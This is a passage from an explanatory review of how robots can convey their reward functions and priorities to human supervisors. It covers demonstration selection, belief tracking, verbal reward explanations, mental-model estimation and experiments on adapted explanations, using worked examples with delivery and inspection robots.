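| 3 | Around the mud | Through the mud | Neither |
| 6 | Around the mud | Around the mud | Driving through the mud |

When the robot drives through mud, the person who thinks its penalty for mud is 6 learns a lot. Someone who thinks the penalty is 1 expected this, so the demonstration doesn't correct their mistake and may make them more confident in it.

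Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a demonstration tells a person. They divide the size of the region of reward functions the person considers possible before the demonstration by its size afterwards. Suppose that, after seeing the detour, someone thinks the robot's penalty for crossing mud could be anything from 2 to 10. Seeing the robot drive through mud then narrows the range to between 2 and 4. Its width falls from 8 to 2, so the ratio is 4. Someone who already thought the penalty was between 2 and 4 would learn nothing from the demonstration, and the ratio would be 1.

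On a square grid, the robot could not narrow the range any further with a single patch of mud, because any detour between the same two squares adds an even number of steps. It could do so if the direct route crossed three patches. The robot would then lose 9 points to the mud, so it would accept a detour of eight extra steps but refuse one of ten, which would put the penalty for each patch between 8/3 and 10/3 points, or about 2.7 and 3.3. Whether the extra precision is worth the effort depends on the maps the person will face, since anyone who puts the penalty strictly between 2 and 4 points will already predict the robot correctly whenever it chooses between one patch and a detour.

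People may also find some demonstrations easier to understand than others. Li, Scalise and colleagues (2017) varied the paths in a robot's demonstrations. Changes of direction helped people understand which areas the robot preferred and predict its path in new places. Paths that mixed preferred and non-preferred areas made those preferences harder to understand. This could be a problem for the delivery robot, because it has to drive through some mud to show that its dislike of mud has a limit.

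The method also assumes that the person already knows which features count. Lee and colleagues told their participants the features in both studies, and Huang and colleagues assume the person knows them, leaving it to future work to establish what they are. But Ana, the supervisor, has never heard of the penalty for passing hot pipework. When she sees the robot take the long walkway, she can't explain the choice by adjusting the weight on distance, because no weight makes that route the best. She would first have to guess that heat matters, and a penalty for narrow spaces or poor lighting would also explain the detour.

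### Choosing what to show

A robot could give far more demonstrations than anyone would want to watch. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two ways to choose which ones to show. One is to use a rule of thumb, such as picking situations where the best action is much better than the worst. The other is machine teaching, which assumes the student learns in a particular way and looks for the smallest set of examples that would teach such a student the right answer.

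The choice therefore depends on which alternatives we assume the student has in mind. In the usual version of inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, each alternative departs from the robot's route by one action and then follows the robot's own policy. These alternatives are easy to compute, but some are odd. For example, the robot might avoid one patch of mud and then drive through another. Few people would expect that, because no single penalty for mud would explain it.

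The 2022 method instead starts from a range of reward functions that the person might think the robot has. It samples from this range and works out the route that each sampled function would lead the person to expect. The robot then gives the demonstration that rules out the most functions, updates the range and repeats. This resembles model reconciliation, except that the person has to work out the correction.

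Researchers can use the same idea to predict which test questions people will find hard. A question is easy if most of the reward functions a person still considers possible lead to the right answer. For the person who thinks the penalty for mud is equally likely to be any value from 2 to 10, the whole range gives the right answer if going around takes two extra steps. If it takes four, only values up to 4 do, which is a quarter of the range.

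To test both ideas, Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and analysed the results of 212. The participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three small grid games, one of them the delivery task, and then predicted the robot's route on six new maps per game. Mud and other objects appeared as abstract shapes so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about the real things. Participants found the best route in 86% of the tests that the method rated easy, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, so the method predicted difficulty well.

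The demonstrations that took people's expectations into account did not improve scores overall. People who saw them got 44% right on hard tests, compared with 37% for people who saw demonstrations chosen by the older method. On easy tests they did worse, with 83% against 90%, and they reported more mental effort. Both sets of demonstrations contained the same information in theory, so the difference came from how people took it in. The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected. A supervisor who only needs to predict routine behaviour might be better off with less surprising examples, but the improvement on hard tests matters more if a wrong prediction in those cases could do serious harm.

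### Tracking what the learner believes

The 2022 method assumed that people learned everything a demonstration could teach them. To correct this assumption, a robot needs to estimate what the learner believes and revise that estimate when the learner makes a mistake. Lee and colleagues' 2024 system does this with a particle filter, a standard technique for tracking something that can't be observed directly. Each particle is a reward function that the learner might believe the robot has, weighted by how likely they are to believe it.

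After a demonstration, particles consistent with it keep their weight, and the others lose weight along a smooth exponential curve, according to how far they are on the wrong side of the boundary. As a simpler example, suppose there are only four particles, and a particle's weight halves for every point it is on the wrong side of the boundary. The robot gives the two earlier demonstrations, then tests the learner on a new map where avoiding a patch of mud takes four extra steps. The learner wrongly predicts that the robot will go around the mud.

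| Believed cost of mud | At the start | After the two-step detour | After driving through mud | After the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 29% | 47% | 42% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% | 24% | 42% |
| 7 | 25% | 29% | 6% | 11% |

After each step, the filter scales the weights to add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The correct cost of 3 has the largest weight after the two demonstrations. But the learner's answer makes sense only if they think mud costs more than 4, so the chance that they believe this rises from 29% to 53%. The filter estimates what the learner believes, whether or not it is true. The robot should now give another demonstration that sets an upper limit on the cost of mud.

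Reducing the weights of inconsistent beliefs, rather than deleting them, accounts for the chance that the learner missed or forgot something. With deletion, the demonstrations would leave only the particle at 3, the wrong answer would delete that one too, and the robot would have no estimate of what the learner thought.

The filter also has to avoid putting nearly all its weight on a few particles. The system checks for this using the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, it falls from 4 at the start to about 2.7 after the test. When it drops below a threshold, the system draws a new set of particles, favouring the more likely beliefs. If the evidence conflicts too strongly with every particle in the set, the system resets the filter. The earlier method of Huang and colleagues kept the same candidate reward functions throughout and changed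 only their probabilities, so it could not add new candidates near the likely answer.

To choose the next demonstration, the robot picks several likely particles that are far apart, each representing a belief the person might hold, and works out what a person with each belief would expect to see. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a later paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), also bases the choice of demonstrations on probabilities over what the user might believe.

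### Teaching with tests

The 2024 system divides the reward function into short lessons, such as the limits on the cost of mud. Each lesson follows the same steps:

1. The robot gives demonstrations that each add one new constraint.
2. The learner predicts the robot's route on a new map.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the robot shows the correct route next to the learner's.
4. The robot gives a simpler demonstration aimed at that mistake, followed by another test.
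5. If the learner is still wrong, the robot continues with tests and feedback until they get it right.

Lee and colleagues took two ideas from education research. People learn best from material slightly beyond what they can already do, and taking a test both shows what they know and helps them learn.

The researchers recruited 206 people online and analysed 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations, which the researchers chose in advance with the 2022 method. Another also took tests and saw the correct answers. The third got the full loop, including the extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. Everyone learned the delivery task and a harder one, in which a robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later moves. To predict its route, people had to consider both how far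 the robot was from the skateboard and how far it still had to go after picking it up.

The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the predicted route is than the robot's real one. For example, if someone expects a detour that loses 10 points and the robot takes a route that loses 9, the regret is 1. Regret is lower for a near miss than for a prediction that is far off, while a count of correct answers would mark both as wrong.

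| Group | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and correct answers | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.24 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone. The middle group did not differ reliably from either of the others. Most of the gain came from the skateboard task, where the full loop reduced regret from 0.62 to 0.33. Judging from the overall averages, the drop in the delivery task was much smaller, from about 0.22 to 0.15. People may not need the full loop to learn a robot's priorities when those priorities are simple.

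It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fitting the lessons to each learner. People in the full loop also practised predicting routes, which was the task in the final test, while people who saw only demonstrations did not. The fairest comparison for the extra teaching is with the group that took tests and saw the answers, and the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

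The groups reported similar understanding of the robot, even though their test results differed. In the skateboard task, people rated the version with tests but no extra teaching as less usable than demonstrations alone (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. A robot that points out mistakes without helping to fix them might annoy a supervisor in the same way.

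### Approximate learners

In theory, one demonstration can be enough to teach someone a robot's whole reward function. Huang and colleagues showed this with a simulated self-driving car whose reward function balanced distance from other cars against speed, smoothness and progress. Among 21,216 traffic situations, their software found one where every other reward function they considered would have produced a slightly different path, so an ideal learner could rule out all the others at once. A real person probably couldn't see such small differences, let alone work out which reward function each path belonged to.

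The researchers therefore tried several models of a learner who is approximately right. In some, the learner rejects a reward function only if its best path is too far from the one they saw. In others, a reward function becomes less likely as this distance d grows, in proportion to e^(−λd), where λ sets how sharply the learner distinguishes between paths. The distance could be the difference in reward or the physical gap between the paths. The learner might also notice only the car's general strategy, such as whether it merged ahead of or behind another car.

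Each model led to a different set of examples, which the researchers showed to different groups of people online. After leaving out those who failed an attention check, they had 161 participants. In each of six new situations, participants predicted which of four paths the car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive if the prediction was right and negative if it was wrong.

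The number of examples made no difference to the scores. The most successful model assumed that people reject a reward function when its path looks too different from what they saw. It did better than the model of a perfect learner, but the researchers picked it as the best of five approximate models after seeing the results, so the comparison looks somewhat stronger than it is. The model also did not reliably do better than a set of random situations.

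The researchers then noticed that people who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge ahead. These people did worse on the merge-behind test than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers added examples so that people saw every strategy, the best model did beat the random situations, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, before any correction for the number of comparisons).

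The delivery robot could mislead people in the same way. Someone who sees it go around mud several times may conclude that it never drives through mud, although a perfect learner would know only that the penalty for mud is at least 2. Similarly, a supervisor who watches an inspection robot on ordinary days may see hundreds of trips along the corridor and none along the walkway. A useful set of demonstrations should therefore include a case on each side of the point where the robot's choice changes.

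### People who copy instead

An approximate learner still tries to work out what the robot values, but people might instead remember what the robot did and expect it to do the same in any situation that looks similar. Computer scientists call this imitation learning. Someone who has seen the delivery robot go around mud might expect it to go around every patch, however long the detour. They would be right on many maps without knowing how long a detour the robot would take to avoid mud.

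Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared the two kinds of learner. They first wrote software that learned either by copying or by inferring rewards, and chose a set of examples to suit each. The software generally did best with examples chosen for its own way of learning. On the medical task below, for instance, the copying software got 67% of the test questions right with examples chosen for copying and 33% with examples chosen for inference.

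The researchers then gave these examples to 147 people. Some predicted which drugs a program would give to simulated HIV patients, based on bar charts of test results. Others predicted how a program would move across a grid of coloured squares. Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions.

In the medical task, 78% of people described copying and only one person described inferring rewards. People shown the examples meant for copying got 45% of the answers right, compared with 33% for people shown the other examples, where guessing would give 25%. In the grid task, 15% described copying and 27% described inferring rewards, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Scores in this task depended on how people reasoned, not on which examples they saw. Those who inferred rewards got 66% right and those who copied got 27%, not far above the 20% expected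 from guessing.

Lage and colleagues suggest that people copy more in unfamiliar settings. Inferring rewards is probably also harder when people can't work out what each action will lead to. Most people can see that a step to the left leads to a blue square, but few can predict how a drug will change six measurements in a patient's blood. A supervisor may have similar trouble with a robot that has complicated machinery, in which case varied examples of typical situations could be more useful than a few cleverly chosen ones. The evidence on how people reason is limited, though, because it comes from short descriptions they gave after the task.

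Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), collected people's reasoning during the task. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations of the delivery and skateboard robots, with tests and feedback between them. One group only predicted the robot's routes. A second group also explained each prediction. The third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it and corrected it. Narayan based the wrong routes on common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. Everyone took a final test, and 30 people returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later.

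The teaching methods did not produce significantly different results on either test, or significantly different changes between the tests. The groups that gave explanations improved slightly by the later test, while the other group got slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining helps people remember, but each group had only 8 to 12 people at the later test, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

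The written explanations are more informative. Narayan classified the 25 people who gave them by the kind of reasoning they used most often.

| Main kind of reasoning | People |
|---|---|
| Inferring rewards and costs | 15 |
| Restating the task or its instructions | 4 |
| Saying how confident or confused they were | 3 |
| Copying earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

One person who inferred rewards wrote that they were "testing my theory of green's value" (green was the recharging station). Another, who copied a demonstration, wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." People who inferred rewards also predicted what the robot would do better than most of the others, as in the grid task of Lage and colleagues.

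This supports using inverse reinforcement learning to model how most people reason in small grid tasks, but ten of the 25 mainly wrote something else. Asking for explanations may also have encouraged people to think about rewards, and nobody knows how the group that gave no explanations was reasoning. The people who inferred rewards may have scored better because they were more attentive or better at puzzles. A robot that assumes everyone infers rewards will probably choose poor examples for some of its supervisors.

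### Stating priorities in words

The delivery robot could also say that crossing mud is as bad as taking three actions. This gives the exact number in one sentence, while the two demonstrations only put it between 2 and 4. It also works for someone who would otherwise copy the demonstrations. But the listener still has to use the number to predict what the robot will do, which gets harder as more features interact. Some priorities are also hard to put into words or numbers. Lee and colleagues give the example of how aggressively a car drives, which people might recognise more easily from watching it merge.

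Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared many ways to explain a reward function. As the number of features grew, people understood the reward function less well and found the task more demanding. Giving people the reward information directly worked well whether there were few features or many, but full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Grouping related features was the next most effective method, and it came with a lower workload when the reward function was complex.

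These results are compatible with the case for demonstrations, partly because people can understand a reward function in different ways. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed several measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches the real one. The measures reflected two things, whether the person has the right features and weights and whether their idea of the reward function leads to the right behaviour. Someone could remember that the penalty for mud is 3 and still choose the wrong route on a complicated map, while someone else could predict every route without being able to name a number. Huang and colleagues want only that ability to predict behaviour from a passenger in a self-driving car.

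Grouping features is a way to say less without leaving anything out altogether. Suppose an inspection robot loses 1 point per metre on concrete, 2 on gravel, 9 on wet grating and 10 next to hot pipework. A supervisor could learn all four numbers, or only that the first two surfaces cost about 1.5 and the other two about 9.5. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use information theory to find such groups automatically. Their method looks for the grouping Z that maximises

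I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z).

Here X is the features, Y is the reward and Z is the groups. I(Y; Z) measures how many bits of information the groups contain about the reward, and I(X; Z) measures how many they contain about the features. A higher β gives simpler explanations. The researchers also measure distortion, the error in predicting the reward from the groups.

If the four surfaces are equally common, the options compare as follows.

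| Explanation | Detail, in bits | Average error in the cost per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate costs | 2 | 0 |
| Two groups | 1 | 0.5 |
| One average cost of 5.5 | 0 | 4 |

Using two groups halves the detail and adds only a small error on average. But a supervisor who hears only about the groups can't predict whether the robot will choose wet grating or hot pipework when it has to cross one of them. The best grouping therefore depends on which choices the robot is likely to face.

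In experiments with a navigation task and a task of collecting coloured samples, Sanneman and colleagues found that more detailed explanations went with a higher workload, and explanations with more distortion went with a poorer grasp of the features and their values. Distortion was also related to how well people understood the robot's behaviour in the navigation task, but not in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to show clearly on a screen. Designers can use the calculation as a guide to how much the robot should say, but they still have to test whether people can read the explanation.

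A robot can combine words with demonstrations. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Roykrong Sukkerd, Reid Simmons and David Garlan which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. The delivery robot could say that mud carries the same penalty as three actions, then show one detour it takes and one it refuses.

Words have a further advantage when the robot's priorities are wrong. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah argue that people can teach a robot its reward function faster if they see where the robot's current version falls short. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) likewise uses targeted explanations to recover from misaligned rewards. If the delivery robot has learned a penalty of 3 for mud when it should be 10, a supervisor who hears the number can object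 at once, while one who only watches has to see the robot drive through mud it should have avoided and then work out why.

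## How can a robot find out what its supervisor knows, and does adapting to it help?

To choose between an explanation for Ana and one for Ben, the inspection robot needs to estimate what each of them believes. Unlike the software in the 2018 rescue experiments, it has no exact record of how their mental models differ from its own, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as what a supervisor asks, which actions puzzle them and what they have already heard. Watching supervisors do the job isn't enough because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book, this shows how a person would do the task, which may differ from what they expect of the robot.

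### What people assume from a robot's appearance

People have expectations before a robot explains anything. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, described as a household helper. On a published scale of human-likeness from 0 to 100, the robots score about 10 (a machine with a gripper arm), 46 (the humanoid Nao) and 97 (Nadine, which looks very much like a woman). Each participant read about ten actions, such as suggesting a nearby cafe, and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot.

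The researchers sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they credited the robot with human mental capacities, such as knowing, wanting or perceiving. "It saw creases in the fabric" counted, but an answer about sensors or programming did not. Answers that credited the robot with such capacities made up 64% of the total for the least human-like robot, a gripper arm, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The link with appearance was weak (a correlation of 0.18), and the researchers tested many categories without correcting for the number of tests. The high share for the gripper arm is more striking, because it suggests that people expect explanations in human terms even from a plain machine.

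This could mislead a supervisor. Someone who expects the inspection robot to have "seen" scaffolding may assume that it recognises scaffolding as a person would, when its sensors only register that something is in the way. A designer can allow for such assumptions, but because they are much the same for everyone, they don't help the robot tell Ana from Ben. Only two of the 1,800 answers explicitly mentioned an alternative action that could serve as a foil, so a robot may have to ask what the person expected instead. Kopecka and Such note that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would find most useful.

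Researchers have developed several ways to get a more specific estimate.

| What the robot uses | What it works out |
|---|---|
| Actions that earlier users marked as puzzling | Which facts would make those actions look sensible |
| A list of beliefs the person might hold | Corrections that work for all of them, or a question that tells them apart |
| The person's expertise | How detailed their mental model is |
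| Explanations the person has already heard | What they probably still remember |
| Arguments the person makes or accepts | How likely they are to hold each belief |

### Learning from the actions that puzzle people

A robot can learn from people's reactions without having a machine-readable version of their mental model. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* by Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) uses the example of a robot that carries packages from warehouse racks to a dispatch chute. The robot sometimes detours to a docking station, where it can recharge its battery and where fragile boxes must be inspected.

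Suppose a new employee marks the detour as inexplicable. Telling them a fact about the station, such as that it recharges batteries, won't help if they think the battery is full. The mark shows which action is puzzling, but not which belief makes it puzzling. An employee who has mixed up the box codes might expect an inspection and mark the drive straight to the chute as inexplicable, and no fact about the chute would clear that up.

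The researchers' software therefore learns from earlier users which messages make which steps look sensible. Each training example consists of a step the robot took, the messages the person had received, and whether the person found the step explicable. A decision tree learns to predict people's reactions from the steps and messages. The software then chooses the messages that minimise

(cost of the messages) + α × (number of steps predicted to look odd).

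Suppose the robot has a full battery and a fragile box, the detour takes four steps, each message costs 1, and α is 1.

| Messages | Cost | Steps that still look odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The station recharges batteries | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| This box is fragile | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Fragile boxes need inspection at the station | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The box is fragile, and fragile boxes need inspection | 2 | 0 | 2 |

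The robot only needs to state the inspection rule, because the person can infer from it that the box must be fragile. Under standard model reconciliation, the robot would state both facts, because the method assumes that people change only the beliefs the robot corrects.

The researchers found this shortcut in data from real users. They recruited 45 people online and left out seven who saw nothing odd in the robot's first trip. The other 38 each watched eight trips and received messages along the way. The decision tree predicted their reactions with about 93.5% accuracy on data it had not learned from, and it predicted that the inspection rule alone would make the detour look sensible. The accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always predicted "ordinary" would also score well if most steps looked ordinary to most people.

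The tree's main weakness is that it predicts how a typical user will react. The participants were unusually alike because the researchers had given them all the same facts at the start. Ana and Ben would need separate trees, and the robot would have to find out which one to use. The researchers suggest sorting users into types and inferring a new user's type from the actions they mark. The tree also predicts the reaction to each step from the current situation alone, so it could fail to predict that a supervisor will be puzzled when the robot stops at the station for the second time in an hour.

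### Allowing for several possible beliefs

Another approach is to list the beliefs a person might hold and find an explanation that works for all of them. If k points are uncertain, there are 2ᵏ possible mental models. In the inspection robot's detour, the supervisor may or may not know about the pipework penalty, and may or may not think the walkway is closed, which gives four models. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the supervisor doesn't know about the penalty and an independent 10% chance that they think the walkway is closed.

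| Possible mental model | Probability | Detour looks best with no explanation? | After hearing about the pipework? | After also hearing that the walkway is open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 36% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's | 54% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ben's | 4% | No | No | Yes |
| Carla's | 6% | No | No | Yes |
| Total chance of success | | 36% | 90% | 100% |

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues call this total the explanation's robustness, and they call an explanation with 100% robustness "conformant". A conformant explanation also suits a group, so one message could satisfy Ana, Ben and Carla together, but most listeners hear something they already know.

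The robot could instead ask whether the supervisor thinks the walkway is open. In 90% of cases the answer is yes, and the robot only has to mention the pipework. Otherwise it gives both corrections. On average, the supervisor gets 1.1 corrections instead of 2, but also has to answer a question. Asking is worthwhile only if answering the question is easier than reading the correction, or if one answer makes several corrections unnecessary. When many points are uncertain, the robot may have to ask a lot of questions or give a lot of information, as noted in the 2019 warehouse paper.

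The book's example is a rescue robot that is unsure about four things, including whether its commander thinks it can use its hands. This gives 16 possible mental models, and three corrections cover them all. The software builds two versions of the model, one where every uncertain point makes the task as easy as possible and one where every point makes it as hard as possible. A plan that works in the hardest version works in all of them, and if it is also the best plan in the easiest version, no model in the set allows a better one. For ten uncertain points, this means testing two models instead of 1,024 for each set of corrections.

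The guarantee covers only the beliefs on the list. Even a conformant explanation can fail if a supervisor thinks the walkway is too icy for the robot's wheels and the designer never considered ice.

### Judging how much detail a person needs

A robot can also assume that a beginner has a simplified version of its model. For example, a new user of Fetch might think only about whether the robot is "ready to drive", without distinguishing its arm from its torso. The robot could then say that tucking makes it ready, which is easier to follow than the full list of requirements. But a supervisor's level of expertise is a poor guide to their particular mistakes. Ben could know the robot's costs better than anyone and still think the walkway is closed.

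Keeping a record of earlier conversations gives a more individual estimate. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* by Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), a large language model reads each explanation the robot gives and lists what the user should have learned from it, such as that obstacles can block the robot. The system stores each item with its date. When the user asks another question, it does the following:

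1. It writes a full explanation.
2. It searches the user's record for related items.
3. It estimates the chance that the user still remembers each one.
4. It shortens the explanation according to how much the user probably knows, down to a single sentence if necessary.

If the search finds nothing related, the user gets the full explanation. The chance of remembering an item after time t is e^(−λt), a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885. If λ were 0.05 per day, the chance would be about 70% after a week and 22% after 30 days.

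The researchers tested the system with simulated conversations about a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen robot. The user had asked about two topics a week or a month earlier, and now asked about one of them or a new one. The system was supposed to shorten its explanation only if the user had asked about the topic before. Whether it did so depended on what it used to search the record.

| What the system used to search the record | Cut in length for a familiar topic after a week | Cut in length for a new topic after a week |
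|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 35% | 32% |
| The robot's full explanation | 39% | 3% |

A user's question is a poor guide to what they need to hear, because the same question can call for different answers. A user who asks why the robot didn't pick up the apple may need to hear that the apple was out of reach or that the robot hadn't seen it. After a month, the better version cut familiar explanations by only 26%, as it should if people forget. But even that version found only about half of the related items in the record.

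No real users took part, so it is unknown whether people understand the shorter explanations. The record shows what the robot has told the user, not necessarily what they took in, and it omits any mistaken beliefs they picked up elsewhere. It could stop the robot from telling Ana about the pipework twice, but it wouldn't reveal that Ben thinks the walkway is closed.

### Inferring beliefs from an argument

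People are more likely to reveal mistaken beliefs when they argue back. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, start with a set of possible mental models and update the probability of each after every argument. This resembles the particle filter for demonstrations, but the evidence is what people say and how convincing they find each argument.

The researchers' worked example starts with eight equally likely models. The software presents an argument that fits two of them, and the person gives it a confidence rating of 0.6. The person then makes a counterargument that fits two other models, with a probability of 0.9.

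| Models | At the start | After the software's argument | After the person's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that fit the software's argument | 25% | 67% | 8% |
| Two that fit the person's argument | 25% | 11% | 90% |
| The other four | 50% | 22% | 2% |

The rating of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.67 because people don't all use a confidence scale in the same way. For a rating c that is above s, the conversion is

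p = 0.5 + 0.5 × ((c − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r).

Here s is the rating a person gives to something they consider 50% likely, and r sets how strongly their ratings distort the probabilities. With s = 0.5 and r = 1.5, a rating of 0.6 means a probability of about 67%. For a more cautious person with s = 0.3, the same rating means about 78%.

To test the method, the researchers had people debate with a chat assistant about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event, and kept data from 184 of them. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments, and ranked four possible views of the venue. The software used the earlier rankings to fit s and r to each person, then predicted the next ranking. In rounds two to four, it predicted better with personal settings than with one setting of s and r for everyone, but in round five it did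 not reliably do so. For estimating how strongly people believed particular arguments, the personal settings were no better than a plain update without the conversion.

An inspection supervisor probably wouldn't rank four views of the robot after every message. They would also use their own words instead of choosing from a menu. The software would then have to translate those words into logic, which the researchers leave to future work. The study measured how well the software estimated beliefs, but not whether better estimates led to better explanations.

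### When the robot and the supervisor use different concepts

Tang and colleagues also assume that the person and the software share a vocabulary. Model reconciliation relies on a similar assumption, since both models are written in the same format. But a supervisor might think of "the sheltered side of the platform" while the robot's model contains only numbered positions and travel costs. If the supervisor asks why the robot isn't starting on the sheltered side, the robot has no fact to correct, because its model doesn't represent a sheltered side.

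*Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (2025) addresses this problem in underwater vehicles by defining ways to extend the robot's model automatically with concepts about space and time that people find useful. In the platform example, an extension might define the sheltered side as positions 12 to 19. The robot could then compare plans that start there with plans that start elsewhere, and answer in the supervisor's terms.

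In a qualitative user study, using the added concepts in both users' questions and the robot's answers helped users express what they wanted from a mission and made the explanations more relevant. This is evidence that people can work with such concepts, but a qualitative study can't measure how much their predictions of the robot improve. Designers also have to anticipate which kinds of concept people will need. The warehouse method partly avoids this problem because it learns from people's reactions, but its messages still have to use words people understand.

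### Do adapted explanations work better?

Two experiments at Delft University of Technology compared adapted explanations with unadapted ones in simulated search and rescue. In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023), 60 people each had eight minutes to rescue victims with a software teammate called RescueBot. They earned six points for each critically injured victim and three for each mildly injured one. RescueBot made suggestions and could add how confident it was, the main factors behind the suggestion, or what would have changed the suggestion.

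One version of RescueBot varied this information at random. The others adapted the amount to an estimate of the person's state:

- **Trust:** RescueBot gave more reasons when people rejected its suggestions.
- **Performance:** It gave more reasons when people were heading for a lower score.
- **Workload:** It gave more reasons when people seemed less busy.

People trusted RescueBot more when it adapted its explanations to their trust or workload than when it varied them at random. They were more satisfied with explanations adapted to their performance (4.23 against 3.74 out of 5), but these explanations lowered the average score from 25.0 to 19.2 points. The researchers think this was because the people who were doing worst had the most to read. The extra reading left them less time to rescue victims and could put them further behind.

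Three adaptive versions and five measures allow up to 15 comparisons with the random version, so chance could easily account for one of the four reliable differences. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret. It is an improvement only if participants had trusted RescueBot too little, but the trust version gave extra reasons to anyone who rejected its suggestions, including people who had good grounds for rejecting them.

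In a master's thesis, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) gave people a role closer to a supervisor's. Each of the 46 participants led a team with a search robot and a rescue robot. The leader made decisions but couldn't steer the robots, which sometimes acted alone and sometimes gave or asked for advice. One group got explanations in a style chosen for the leader's role, and the other got random styles. Kap kept the amount of information equal, so any difference would come from the style.

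| Measure | Random style | Adapted style | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors rescued | 34.4% | 36.2% | No |
| Situation awareness (out of 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | No |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with explanations (out of 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | Yes |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | Yes |
| Feeling that the robot took account of them (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.7 | Yes |

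Adaptation made people feel they understood the robots better, but there was no sign that they knew more about what the robots were doing. People whose robots adapted to them also followed the robots' advice less often (4.7 times on average, against 6.2), despite trusting the robots more. The robots didn't give everyone the same amount of advice, so these counts are only roughly comparable.

The styles may also not have been adapted to the leader's role. To choose them, Kap asked 21 people to rank five styles in nine situations, imagining themselves first as the leader and then as the robot. None of the rescue volunteers Kap invited responded, so non-experts took part instead. Their preferences didn't differ reliably between the two roles, and as the leader they ranked the same style first, on average, in every situation. To create some variation, Kap alternated between this style and the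 runner-up. The experiment therefore mostly compared popular styles with a random mixture, and consistency alone may have made the popular styles seem more reliable.

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) similarly found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration, but not how well they performed.

### Why adapting may not help

Verhagen and colleagues adapted the amount of information to a person's state, and Kap adapted the style to a role, so neither Delft experiment tested calibrated explanations. If Ben wrongly thinks the walkway is closed, a longer or better-worded message about the pipework won't correct him. In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested closed-loop teaching that did respond to particular mistakes. Regret was 43% lower than with demonstrations alone, although practice may explain much of the difference.

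Adapting the content has its own risk, which is that the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the robot guesses whether it is talking to Ana or Ben and gives only the correction that person needs. This saves one correction compared with giving both. If the guess is right with probability q and a failed explanation costs as much as reading F extra corrections, guessing is better only when

1 + (1 − q) × F < 2, which means F < 1 / (1 − q).

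At 80% accuracy, a failure has to cause less trouble than five corrections. That is plausible if the supervisor can ask again, but not if they halt the robot in the middle of an inspection.

Kap's experiment may also have missed some real benefits. Everyone scored above 60 for situation awareness, partly because the marking was generous. A participant who placed the robot 15 squares off in both directions still got 6 points out of 10. With 23 people in each group, the experiment was also likely to detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and the difference in situation awareness was about 0.2. A benefit was unlikely to show up in the number of survivors rescued, because both groups got the same information and nobody had time to save everyone.

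Random explanations are also a weak baseline. A designer who doesn't adapt explanations would normally choose one good version and use it for everyone. A stricter test would give half the supervisors explanations fitted to their own beliefs and the other half explanations fitted to someone else's. Both groups would get explanations of similar quality and length, so if the first group predicted the robot better, the improvement would have to come from the fit.

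## What should the robot say, how much, and when?

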